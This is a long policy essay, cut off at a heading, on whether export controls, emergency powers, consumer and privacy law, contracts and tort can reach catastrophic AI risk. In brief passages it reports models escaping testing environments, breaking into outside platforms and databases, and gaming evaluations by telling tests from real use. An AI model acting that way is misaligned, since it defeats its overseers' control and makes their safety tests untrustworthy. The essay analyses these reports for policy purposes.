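# Whether Non-Legislative AI Levers Reach Catastrophic Risk or Only Near-Term Harms

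## What non-legislative levers are and what it would mean for them to reach catastrophic risk

A non-legislative lever is a way to constrain AI companies that needs no new statute because it rests on existing law, contract or executive power. The name is slightly misleading, since most of these levers come from statutes, some of them very old, that legislators wrote with other businesses in mind, such as arms exporters, pill sellers and charitable hospitals. They count as non-legislative because an official, a court or a private party can use them against an AI company now.

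Governments and litigants have mostly used non-legislative levers against fraud, misuse of personal data, injury to individual users and foreign access to technology. People disagree about whether these levers can also address catastrophic risk from frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. In practice, a lever could do so in two ways. It might force pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its release to users. Or it might impose a capability limit, a rule on how capable a model a company may build, rather than on who may use the model or how.

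### The levers

The US Commerce Department administers export controls by licensing the export of goods, software and technical data. Even showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum on existing federal powers. The department can impose a licence requirement through a general rule or an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Software that a company has published without restriction is generally exempt.

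Emergency and defence-production powers belong to the President. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the President demand information from companies, require them to prioritise government contracts and, at least on paper, allocate materials and facilities. According to LawAI, the term that Congress set in 2019 ended in September 2025, so any new order depends on a later renewal. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block transactions with a foreign element after declaring an emergency. Both statutes let the President issue binding orders to companies.

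The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce consumer protection law and can act against almost any business that deceives its customers or treats them unfairly. Cases often end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company to stated conduct. If the company breaks the order, the enforcer can go to court. The company may also have to pay refunds or penalties.

Privacy enforcement is strongest in Europe. National data-protection authorities apply the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to companies that handle the data of people in Europe, including companies based elsewhere. They can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. They can also order it to stop processing the data, which may force it to shut down a chatbot in that country.

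Charity law applies to very few AI companies, but OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, is one of them. State attorneys general supervise charitable assets on the public's behalf. They can object when a charity restructures, bargain for conditions, or ask a court to remove directors or recover assets.

As a customer, a government agency can write safety terms into a contract, refuse to buy, or exclude a supplier. But it may not use this power to encourage caution. The Pentagon has been in a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, since February 2026. The dispute began over contract terms, and the Pentagon has sought to label the company a supply-chain risk. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an advocacy group's critique of federal AI policy, describes the dispute as a warning to other suppliers.

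Anyone with an injury that the law recognises can sue the developer of a model or a business that used it. The usual remedy is money, paid after the harm. Judges can also issue injunctions, but these are much harder to get for a plaintiff who fears a future disaster than for one who is already hurt.

### How large a harm has to be

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large damage from one event, through misuse of a model or through a model acting outside human control. California has put numbers on it. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

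- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

Any threshold looks arbitrary at the edge, so the difference between 50 victims and 51 matters less than the wording about oversight. Suppose a criminal gang steers a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network and sixty patients die. The attack seems to fall outside the second item because the gang supplied the human oversight, though it would be included if the model had acted alone. Most people would call the attack a catastrophe in either case, and that broader sense is the useful one for judging levers.

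*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI by cause rather than severity. Malicious use ranges from scams and fake intimate images to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control. Systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market and erosion of human autonomy, arise from wide adoption. The definition in California's SB 53 covers the severe end of malicious use and malfunctions but leaves out systemic risks, since a slow loss of jobs is not a single incident.

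Near-term harm is harm already occurring to identifiable people, such as fraud, a privacy breach or injury to a chatbot user. "Near-term" describes timing and "catastrophic" describes scale, so one capability can produce both kinds of harm, although people often speak of them as opposites. For example, a thief could use a model that is good at finding flaws in hospital software to lock one clinic's records and demand a ransom, which would be a near-term harm and a matter for the police. Another attacker could use the same model to hit every hospital running that software on the same night, killing more than fifty people by morning. A rule requiring the developer to check for this capability before release would be relevant to both attacks, whereas a rule compensating the clinic would do little about the second.

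Recent events also blur the line between catastrophic risk and near-term harm. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. The press release argues for more state power, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, also describes models gaining unauthorised access to external databases. Such an escape is a loss of control however much damage it does. If the damage is small, it is also an ordinary near-term harm to the database's owner, who could presumably sue.

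So we should not sort levers by the size of the harms they have dealt with so far, because a lever with a record of small cases may still act on what would cause a large harm.

### Five tests for a lever

Five questions bring out whether it does.

1. Which hazard does the lever name? An order about data protection may change a model's behaviour in other ways, but only by luck.
2. Does it act before release? Damages paid afterwards can deter, but they cannot undo an epidemic, and once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) nobody can recall them.
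3. Does it order or ask? Companies often agree to requests, especially when they suspect that an order will follow. They can also stop agreeing.
4. Does it govern training, release or conduct? A lever on release leaves internal deployment alone, meaning the company's own use of a model before or without public release. A lever on conduct may leave the model itself alone.
5. Would it survive in court? The main American obstacle is the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance.

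A lever's force alone is a poor guide to whether it reaches catastrophic risk. In a hypothetical case, a company advertises that doctors trust its chatbot more than their own colleagues, though no doctor ever said so. A state attorney general sues under consumer law and wins a $200 million penalty and an order to pull the advertisement.

The order is binding, and its penalty is two hundred times the maximum SB 53 allows for a single violation. It would very probably survive an appeal, because courts have handled false advertising for generations. This lever therefore does about as well as a lever can on the third and fifth questions. But the hazard it addresses is the deception of buyers. It acts after the product is on sale, and it governs only what the company says in its advertisements. However large the penalty, the company could pay it, rewrite the advertisements and, in the same week,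 release a model that helps people culture pathogens, without breaching the order.

If the company had instead advertised, without ever checking, that its model could not help anyone build a weapon, the false statement would concern a catastrophic hazard. The same law would then come much closer to reaching catastrophic risk. It still would not quite reach it, because the easiest way to comply would be to delete the claim and leave the model unchanged.

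### What the statutes already require

People who hold that only legislation can deal with catastrophic risk are comparing non-legislative levers with statutes, which differ in what they do. A statute may require a company to publish a safety plan, require it to test its models, or give an official the power to block a release. A company can publish a plan without running a single test that an outsider would accept, and it can run the required tests, get an alarming result, and release the model anyway.

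SB 53 is mainly a law of the first kind. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, with an effective date of January 1, 2026, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA, these larger developers must publish a framework describing how they assess dangerous capabilities, use outside assessors and decide on release. By the time they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify, and report critical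 safety incidents within 15 days. Only the state attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation.

SB 53 creates a conditional duty to test. A large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, so if the framework promises a test, the company has to run it. But the company writes the framework, and SB 53 sets no minimum test, requires no particular result, and gives nobody the authority to block a model's release. Ziosi and her co-authors present this as a deliberate bargain in which the state lets companies design their own practices, because they hold most of the expertise, and in exchange gets evidence that it can check. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Moses, who is looking for ways to strengthen the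 law, objects in the forum post *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) that nothing in California sets a substantive standard for release. Moses is right about the text, though whether the omission is a fault is a separate question. Legislators did have an alternative in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 and which would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly.

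Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on March 27, 2026, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill from the New York State Senate copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and most of its framework requirement, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million.

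Like a licensing rule, one of its provisions bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and need not include anything about the model's safety. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, and a large developer by definition takes in more than $500 million. A new state office can write rules that require further reports, which may matter more than the filing.

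Illinois has gone further than both. Its governor signed a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger 2026) describes the law's main novelty as a yearly independent audit of developers' safety practices. The audit makes it harder for developers to skip tests they have promised, though it does not itself test their models.

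Unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the EU AI Act of 2024 imposes an outright duty to test. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. (The Act uses this phrase differently from the *International AI Safety Report*, and includes risks from weapons and loss of control.) The provider of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers for breaking them a year later. Providers do not need approval before release, but the Commission can require them to restrict, withdraw,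 or recall a model from the European market, and can fine them if they don't comply. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes a comparable power.

Testing can miss a dangerous capability even when a law or a non-legislative lever compels it, and better legal drafting can't fix this. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

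American proposals go further than current American law, but none of those described here is in force. On November 18, 2026, the Governor of California published recommendations that call for mandatory independent testing through training, development and deployment, a state power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would be a capability limit in the strict sense, or close to one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a power to block unsafe models, in a bill that would also override state AI laws.

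The existing state laws are not entirely secure either. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), another law firm's briefing, explains that a presidential order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In the United States, then, the claim that only a statute can reach catastrophic risk is about statutes that nobody has yet passed. Federal officials used export controls when they forced frontier models out of public use in June 2026.

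## The case that these levers stop at near-term harms

In June 2026 the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The complaint comes from Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release for a bill that would give the government a shutdown power designed for AI. If officials had to borrow a law about exports to deal with a dangerous model, they presumably had nothing better to hand. That suspicion leads to a general argument with three premises:

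1. A lever works only where a particular legal fact exists, such as a deceived consumer, an injured plaintiff, somebody's personal data, a foreign recipient or a contract.
2. A catastrophe that has not happened usually supplies none of these facts.
3. The remedy follows the trigger. It corrects the deception or pays for the injury, and leaves the model as capable as before.

If all of this is right, a non-legislative lever will force safety testing or limit capability only by accident.

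Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, and its engineers discover that the model can break into the control systems of a regional power grid. The company has made no public claims about the model and has no customers for it yet. It trained the model on lawfully obtained data, employs only Americans, and does no business with the government. A worried engineer calls a federal official, who looks for one of the five facts and finds none. In April the company starts selling the model to American customers, and in May somebody uses it to black out four states. By June thousands of people can sue, but none of them could have sued in March, and damages can't bring back patients who died when their ventilators lost power.

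### Triggers that are easy to meet

Nearly every lever needs a trigger, but some triggers are so easy to meet that they hardly restrict the lever's use. To avoid them, the company in the example had to have no foreign staff or customers, which is true of few real companies. LawAI (the Institute for Law and AI) suggests that the President could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to make American laboratories undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. This would depend on how courts read the Act's exemption for "informational materials". If it worked, Americans would probably benefit too, since a company is unlikely to sell a different, untested model at home.

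The Defense Production Act requires even less, because the government can use the Act's power to demand information before anyone has been deceived or injured. President Biden relied on that power in a 2023 executive order. According to LawAI, the order told the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful "dual-use" models report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of their adversarial testing. President Trump has since repealed the order, and a power to collect test results is weaker than a power to require a good result. Still, the order was a non-legislative lever that dealt with dangerous capabilities directly.

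Defenders of the argument can reply that it is strange for public safety to depend on a foreign customer. A company that keeps its model to itself has no customers. And a foreign buyer gives an official permission to act, but no standard for how dangerous a model has to be before he should. Both points are fair, but they concede that the official may act when there is a foreign buyer.

### Harms that have not happened yet

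Some levers are designed to prevent harm. On August 26, 2022, the Commerce Department sent the chipmaker Nvidia an is-informed letter that immediately required a licence to export certain chips to China and Russia. LawAI reports that the department's reason was a risk that the chips would be used for military purposes, and the department could act on that risk without waiting for a weapon to be built.

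Consumer protection law also covers future harm to some extent. Under the federal test, a business practice can be unfair because it has seriously harmed consumers or because it probably will, as long as they cannot reasonably avoid the harm and no benefit outweighs it. The Federal Trade Commission can therefore sue over harm that is only likely. It can also sue a company that gives other people the means to deceive. LawAI argues that if courts accepted that releasing a model without following good safety practice is unfair, the agency could build something like a licensing regime one case at a time.

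The premise that a future catastrophe supplies no trigger therefore overstates the limits of the law as written, but likely harm would still be hard to prove. An enforcer can show that a space heater is likely to cause fires by pointing to the fires it has already caused. Nobody can do the same for an engineered epidemic, so the enforcer would have to rely on test results, most of which belong to the company. It's also unclear whether the victims of an epidemic would count as "consumers" of a chatbot that most of them never used. LawAI cites commentators who call the unfairness rule an "awkward tool" for risks such as weapons development, and in 2024 LawAI saw little sign that the agency wanted to address such risks.

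A better objection to this premise is that large accidents may be preceded by small ones, which have victims. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Representative Lori Trahan warns in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) that this could be the first in a series of escalating accidents. Hugging Face is an identifiable victim of the kind of behaviour that people fear on a larger scale. If it sued and won an order requiring OpenAI to contain its models properly during tests, the order would reduce the risk of a worse escape.

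The strength of this objection depends on the hazard. It is quite persuasive for loss of control, where one can imagine a long series of minor escapes. It is much less persuasive for biological weapons, because a model that gives one competent terrorist a working method may cause no minor incidents before the major one. The objection also depends on the victim's willingness to sue, and a victim that is a technology company may prefer to stay on good terms with a large AI developer.

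### What the remedy changes

The third premise, that remedies leave capability alone, has an apparent counterexample in the Federal Trade Commission's record. LawAI notes that in several cases the agency reached settlements requiring companies to delete models they had developed with illegally collected data. But the deletions punished how the companies had obtained their data, and would have been required regardless of what the models could do. A company under such an order could buy lawful data and train an equally capable replacement.

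The agency's data security cases pose a more serious problem for the premise. Companies had failed to protect their customers' data, and most cases ended in settlements that required them to adopt good security practices and submit to outside audits. These remedies went well beyond compensating the people whose data had leaked, because they changed how the companies worked from then on. An enforcer could require safety testing in the same way. But it would first need a violation that testing was a sensible response to, so what remedies can do still depends on what counts as a trigger.

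The parties to a contract write both the trigger and the remedy themselves. Federal contracts for refrigerators and air conditioners already have to include a clause on tracking ozone-depleting chemicals. LawAI imagines a similar clause forbidding contractors to publish any sufficiently advanced model until a reviewer has judged it safe. A company could avoid the clause by giving up federal money, but any company that wanted the money would have to test such models before releasing them.

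The argument from legal triggers is therefore strong against damages suits and privacy enforcement, reasonably good against consumer protection, and weak against export controls and contract clauses. To cover those last two, its defenders must also argue that officials won't use these powers on frontier models or that courts won't let them.

People also support the argument by pointing out that past enforcement has focused on near-term harms. LawAI's examples include Federal Trade Commission actions against companies that used AI to run fake social media accounts and deceptive chatbots, and an August 2023 action against Automators LLC over exaggerated claims for its AI tools. The suits that state attorneys general have brought against OpenAI over injuries to chatbot users fit the same pattern. However, this pattern comes from individual cases rather than a full count of enforcement actions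 by type of harm. Even a full count would be limited evidence, because no AI catastrophe has yet happened for anyone to sue over. Nearly all past cases would therefore concern near-term harm even if the levers could do much more.

### The Institute for Law and AI's ranking

LawAI's 2024 memorandum is the most systematic attempt to work out what existing federal powers could do. LawAI considers whether they could support "AI Oversight", its term for a comprehensive federal regime. The government would track and license both the hardware used to make frontier systems and the creation of those systems, so a developer would need permission to train one. It would also license their "proliferation", or release to others. LawAI's short answer is "no", partly for reasons of constitutional propriety. It thinks a president should not normally create a licensing programme for a transformative technology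 without Congress.

The long answer is a ranking of powers by how relevant and realistic they are. LawAI included some far-fetched candidates on purpose. The highest-ranked are these:

| Power | Parts of oversight it might serve | LawAI's estimate of use (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Licensing of all three; tracking of hardware and creation | Reasonably likely to be used again |
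| Export controls | Licensing of all three | New uses likely in the near future |
| Emergency powers | Licensing of all three; tracking of hardware and creation | Economic powers already in use; power to close communications equipment unlikely |
| Conditions on federal funding | Licensing of all three; tracking of hardware and creation | Reasonably likely in some capacity |
| Federal Trade Commission | Licensing of creation and proliferation; tracking of creation | Unlikely for licensing, somewhat likely for tracking |
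| Review of foreign investment | Tracking or licensing of hardware and creation | Unlikely to be used directly |

The Atomic Energy Act, copyright and antitrust law, and statutes on biological and chemical weapons come further down the list. The order fairly closely matches the results of testing the premises, since the powers at the top are the ones that do not require a victim. It does not rank the powers by legal strength. LawAI declined to estimate whether any use would survive a challenge, because too much would depend on the details.

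People who think the levers stop at near-term harms can cite LawAI's conclusion that existing powers cannot support a full licensing regime. But such a regime requires more than dealing with one catastrophic hazard, so LawAI's conclusion is compatible with one of those powers being enough for that. A government could, for instance, force every frontier developer to test its models without tracking any chips. LawAI also describes several partial regimes that existing powers might support. It correctly expected new uses of export controls, though not necessarily ones like the June 2026 order.

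### Different reasons for wanting a statute

The best-known call for a statute from inside the industry is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei recalls worrying in 2023 and 2024 that early rules would impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. He writes that transparency laws, export controls on chips and the collection of data on jobs "are not enough".

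His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety. Developers above a threshold of computing power would have to let a qualified third party test their models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then "block or deter deployment" of a model that presented unacceptable risks. This power would be limited to those four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

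Amodei barely discusses whether existing law could do the same things. He argues that the danger now justifies a mandate, but one could agree and still think that export controls already supply part of it. He also has an interest in the outcome. Compulsory testing would cost Anthropic money and might delay its products, but a rich company can bear that more easily than a new competitor can, and a limited statutory power would suit Anthropic better than an unlimited improvised one. None of this makes him wrong, but his own complaint that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes beyond recognition is more awkward for his proposal. If he is right about that, existing levers may be all that anyone has during the years that matter most to him.

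The Center for American Progress wants a statute for nearly the opposite reason. It objects that the President has taken control of model releases "without any explicit statutory authority", and it wants Congress to replace this with a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But if the executive branch already decides when frontier models reach the public, existing levers extend beyond fraud and privacy, so the Center's case for legislation undercuts the claim that they stop at near-term harms.

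Senator Josh Hawley's reason is that he wants testing to continue. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he welcomes the testing that the administration already does informally and says he wants "to put a little more process around it." President Trump sees no need for this. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he posted in September, the same week he called the warnings about AI a hoax. The argument from triggers is a good reply to his claim about criminal power, because a prosecutor generally needs somebody to have committed or attempted a crime. His claim about regulatory power is harder to dismiss after June.

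### The bills in Congress

The most comprehensive bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as California's SB 53. Unlike SB 53, it would have a federal official set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to report at least every six months on whether they were adequately controlling catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. Under the bill, control is adequate when it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model could carry more risk.

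No official would have to approve a model before release. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supports the bill, counts this as a strength because specialists would do the checking and the Commerce Department would step in only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days, while a final order would last 90 days and require a new finding for each renewal. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

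Much would depend on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Under a literal reading, a risk that exists today would be enough, even if the disaster were years away. A court might well require the disaster to be closer.

The bill would also take levers away. Federal officials could use only its emergency power to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so the Commerce Department could not openly repeat its June order on that ground. States could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, a provision aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. An earlier draft was part of a larger package, the Great American AI Act. LawAI had answered "no" to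 relying on existing powers, but still thought Congress should not pass the package as it stood. It wanted narrower limits on state law and stronger federal powers.

Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the evidence. As Lieu describes it, the bill does not require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. The ability to shut down a model would be of little use once the developer had published its weights.

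Other proposals are narrower. A bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department set up a programme to test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI is the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers. OpenAI's blueprint for Congress would make CAISI's evaluation before release compulsory, but Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block the release. Amodei's proposal goes further on this point.

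None of these proposals is law. In early September, LegiScan's page on the FRONTIER Act listed no action beyond the bill's referral to two committees (*US HB9925*, 2026). One of the bill's sponsors had been pressing for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Speaker Mike Johnson said that week that the companies could regulate themselves.

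The midterm elections have somewhat changed the prospects for AI legislation. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump, who opposes new restrictions on American AI companies, will still be able to veto any that pass.

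## The case that they can reach catastrophic risk

The case that existing levers can reach catastrophic risk doesn't depend on the new Congress passing anything. It rests on four arguments: that old statutes are worded very broadly, that companies obey orders before any court has ruled on them, that courts extend duties of care from small injuries to large hazards, and that officials learn from ordinary cases. The arguments are independent, so one can accept some and reject others.

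A lever can reach catastrophic risk directly or indirectly. It has direct reach if somebody can use it to issue an order about a dangerous capability, such as to test whether a model can help with weapons or to keep the model off the market. It has indirect reach if it changes companies' incentives or habits in a way that makes a catastrophe less likely. Indirect reach can be valuable, since a company that fears liability may test for things no official would have thought of. But the company decides how to respond, and it may do something other than test. Defenders of the levers often cite evidence of indirect reach and then conclude that governments can already control dangerous models.

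### Broad words in old statutes

The best example of a law that covers hazards its drafters did not foresee comes from export control. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, drew attention to the US "catch-all" controls in an analysis written under the Biden administration. For more than thirty years, these rules have forbidden anyone to export American goods, software or technology of any type without a licence if the exporter knows that they will help somebody make or use a missile or a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The drafters were worried about widely available items that weapons makers also find useful. Because the rules don't depend on a list of such items, they can cover language models without anyone having to add them to one.

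These rules define "knowledge" broadly. It includes awareness of a high probability, and an exporter who deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing. If the exporter doesn't know, an is-informed letter or even a spoken notice has the same effect as knowledge. A companion rule forbids "US persons", including companies, from supporting the making of these weapons anywhere in the world. According to CSET, this rule applies even when the software is open source, because it regulates the person's conduct rather than the software.

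The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, has since applied the catch-all controls to AI. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns companies that they may need a licence to supply advanced chips or services for training a model on behalf of firms based in China and certain other countries. The warning applies if the supplier knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The controls therefore reach catastrophic risk directly, before the model exists.

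However, the policy statement concerns a customer with a bad purpose, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model has millions of customers, nearly all of them harmless. Like a chemical supplier, the developer knows that one of them might want a weapon, but that is much weaker than knowing that a particular export will probably go into one. CSET itself says the controls don't cover AI development when the developer has neither knowledge nor notice of a link to such weapons, or when the activity takes place wholly inside the United States and involves no foreign person.

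Defenders can answer that Commerce can supply the missing knowledge itself, through its power to inform a company. It has stretched this power before. In October 2022 BIS decided that American support for advanced chip production in China "could involve" a prohibited use, although a chip factory is several steps removed from a warhead. A model that explains how to produce a pathogen is closer to a weapon than that. The wording is therefore broad enough to cover such a model, provided that an official decides to use it and a foreign person is involved.

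Export law also has an indirect effect through what models write. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that technical information can be subject to control whether a person or a model produced it, and that the developer of a closed model is probably the exporter. Civil liability is strict, so the developer would not automatically be excused if a user tricked the model. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without trying to defeat their safeguards. Every model produced information that probably fell under the arms-export rules in at least one category of weapon, though the testers did not build anything to test its accuracy.

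A company that takes this liability seriously has a reason to test its models. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) make that point in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, but most of their article describes how the controls discourage testing. A company may need a licence to show a foreign expert unpublished information about producing a dangerous virus, even in its own office. Commerce's rules often let companies share such information with nationals of allied countries, but the State Department's stricter rules on military agents do not. A licence can take a month or more, and companies want to finish their evaluations in weeks, so they may leave out foreign experts or test less. OpenAI complained to the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". The same law therefore both encourages and discourages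 testing, and it isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

### Compliance before a ruling

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order but complied with it (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

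No court had ruled on the department's authority. Rozenshtein (2026) considered it plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical, because a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the model. The essay mentions a lawsuit filed on June 23 that makes a similar argument. These legal doubts made no practical difference during the eighteen days before the public got Fable 5 back. Access returned on June 30, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. By then, Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government expanded early access, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

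A company has good reason to obey an order even if it might defeat it in court. Breaking export law can bring criminal as well as civil penalties, and a lawsuit may outlast the few months in which a new model is worth the most. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without being ordered to.

But the company that most needs restraining may be the one that refuses to comply. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes this objection to voluntary testing, which cannot bind a developer that is reckless or changes its mind. An order of doubtful legality has a milder form of the same weakness. A developer with little to lose could ignore the order or challenge it in court, and if it won, every other developer would know it could do the same.

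Defenders have a fairly good reply, which is that a frontier developer depends on other firms for chips, data centres and capital, and those firms have plenty to lose even if the developer does not. That dependence makes open defiance difficult, but it does not prevent a lawsuit. Compliance is therefore good evidence that officials can reach today's leading American developers, but weaker evidence that they will still be able to after a court has ruled.

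A power may reach catastrophic risk even if officials use it badly, though they can also secure compliance just as well when they are wrong. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized the directive as the mandatory preclearance that the President's executive order had ruled out ten days earlier, with even less process. Anthropic said that the flaws found through its model were minor and that other public models could find them too. If so, the directive did little for public safety.

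### Duties of care

In 1916 New York's highest court allowed Donald MacPherson to recover damages from Buick after a wooden wheel on his car collapsed. MacPherson had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick, but the court held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people who will foreseeably use its product. The court relied partly on an 1852 decision about a mislabelled jar of poison. By 1973 the duty had grown considerably. In the case of Clarence Borel, an insulation worker who had breathed asbestos for decades, a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and required them to test their products, with an effort proportionate to the danger.

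A duty that began with cases about a jar and a wheel thus grew to include testing and to cover a product that killed enormous numbers of people. Defenders expect something similar from suits over chatbots. If a court finds a developer careless for not checking how its model talks to suicidal teenagers, it may describe the duty in general terms, as reasonable testing for foreseeable dangers. A later plaintiff could cite that decision in a case about a cyberattack. The developer's lawyers would probably advise more testing before such a case arose. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes strengthening the incentive to test with punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

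The main objection is that courts extend a duty after someone has already been hurt. Borel died before his asbestos case reached trial, and thousands of others were already ill. That delay is tolerable if injuries occur gradually, but much less so if they all occur in one week. Courts are also more reluctant to hold a supplier responsible for a stranger's crime, and a biological attack requires a criminal, whereas Buick's wheel broke on its own.

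A case about a small harm can establish that developers have a duty to test, and tests may reveal large dangers as well as small ones. But until somebody is hurt, the duty affects developers mainly through lawyers' guesses about how courts will rule. The duty therefore reaches catastrophic risk indirectly, and would reach it directly only if a court ordered a developer to test for a catastrophic capability or to withhold a model that had one.

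### Learning from smaller cases

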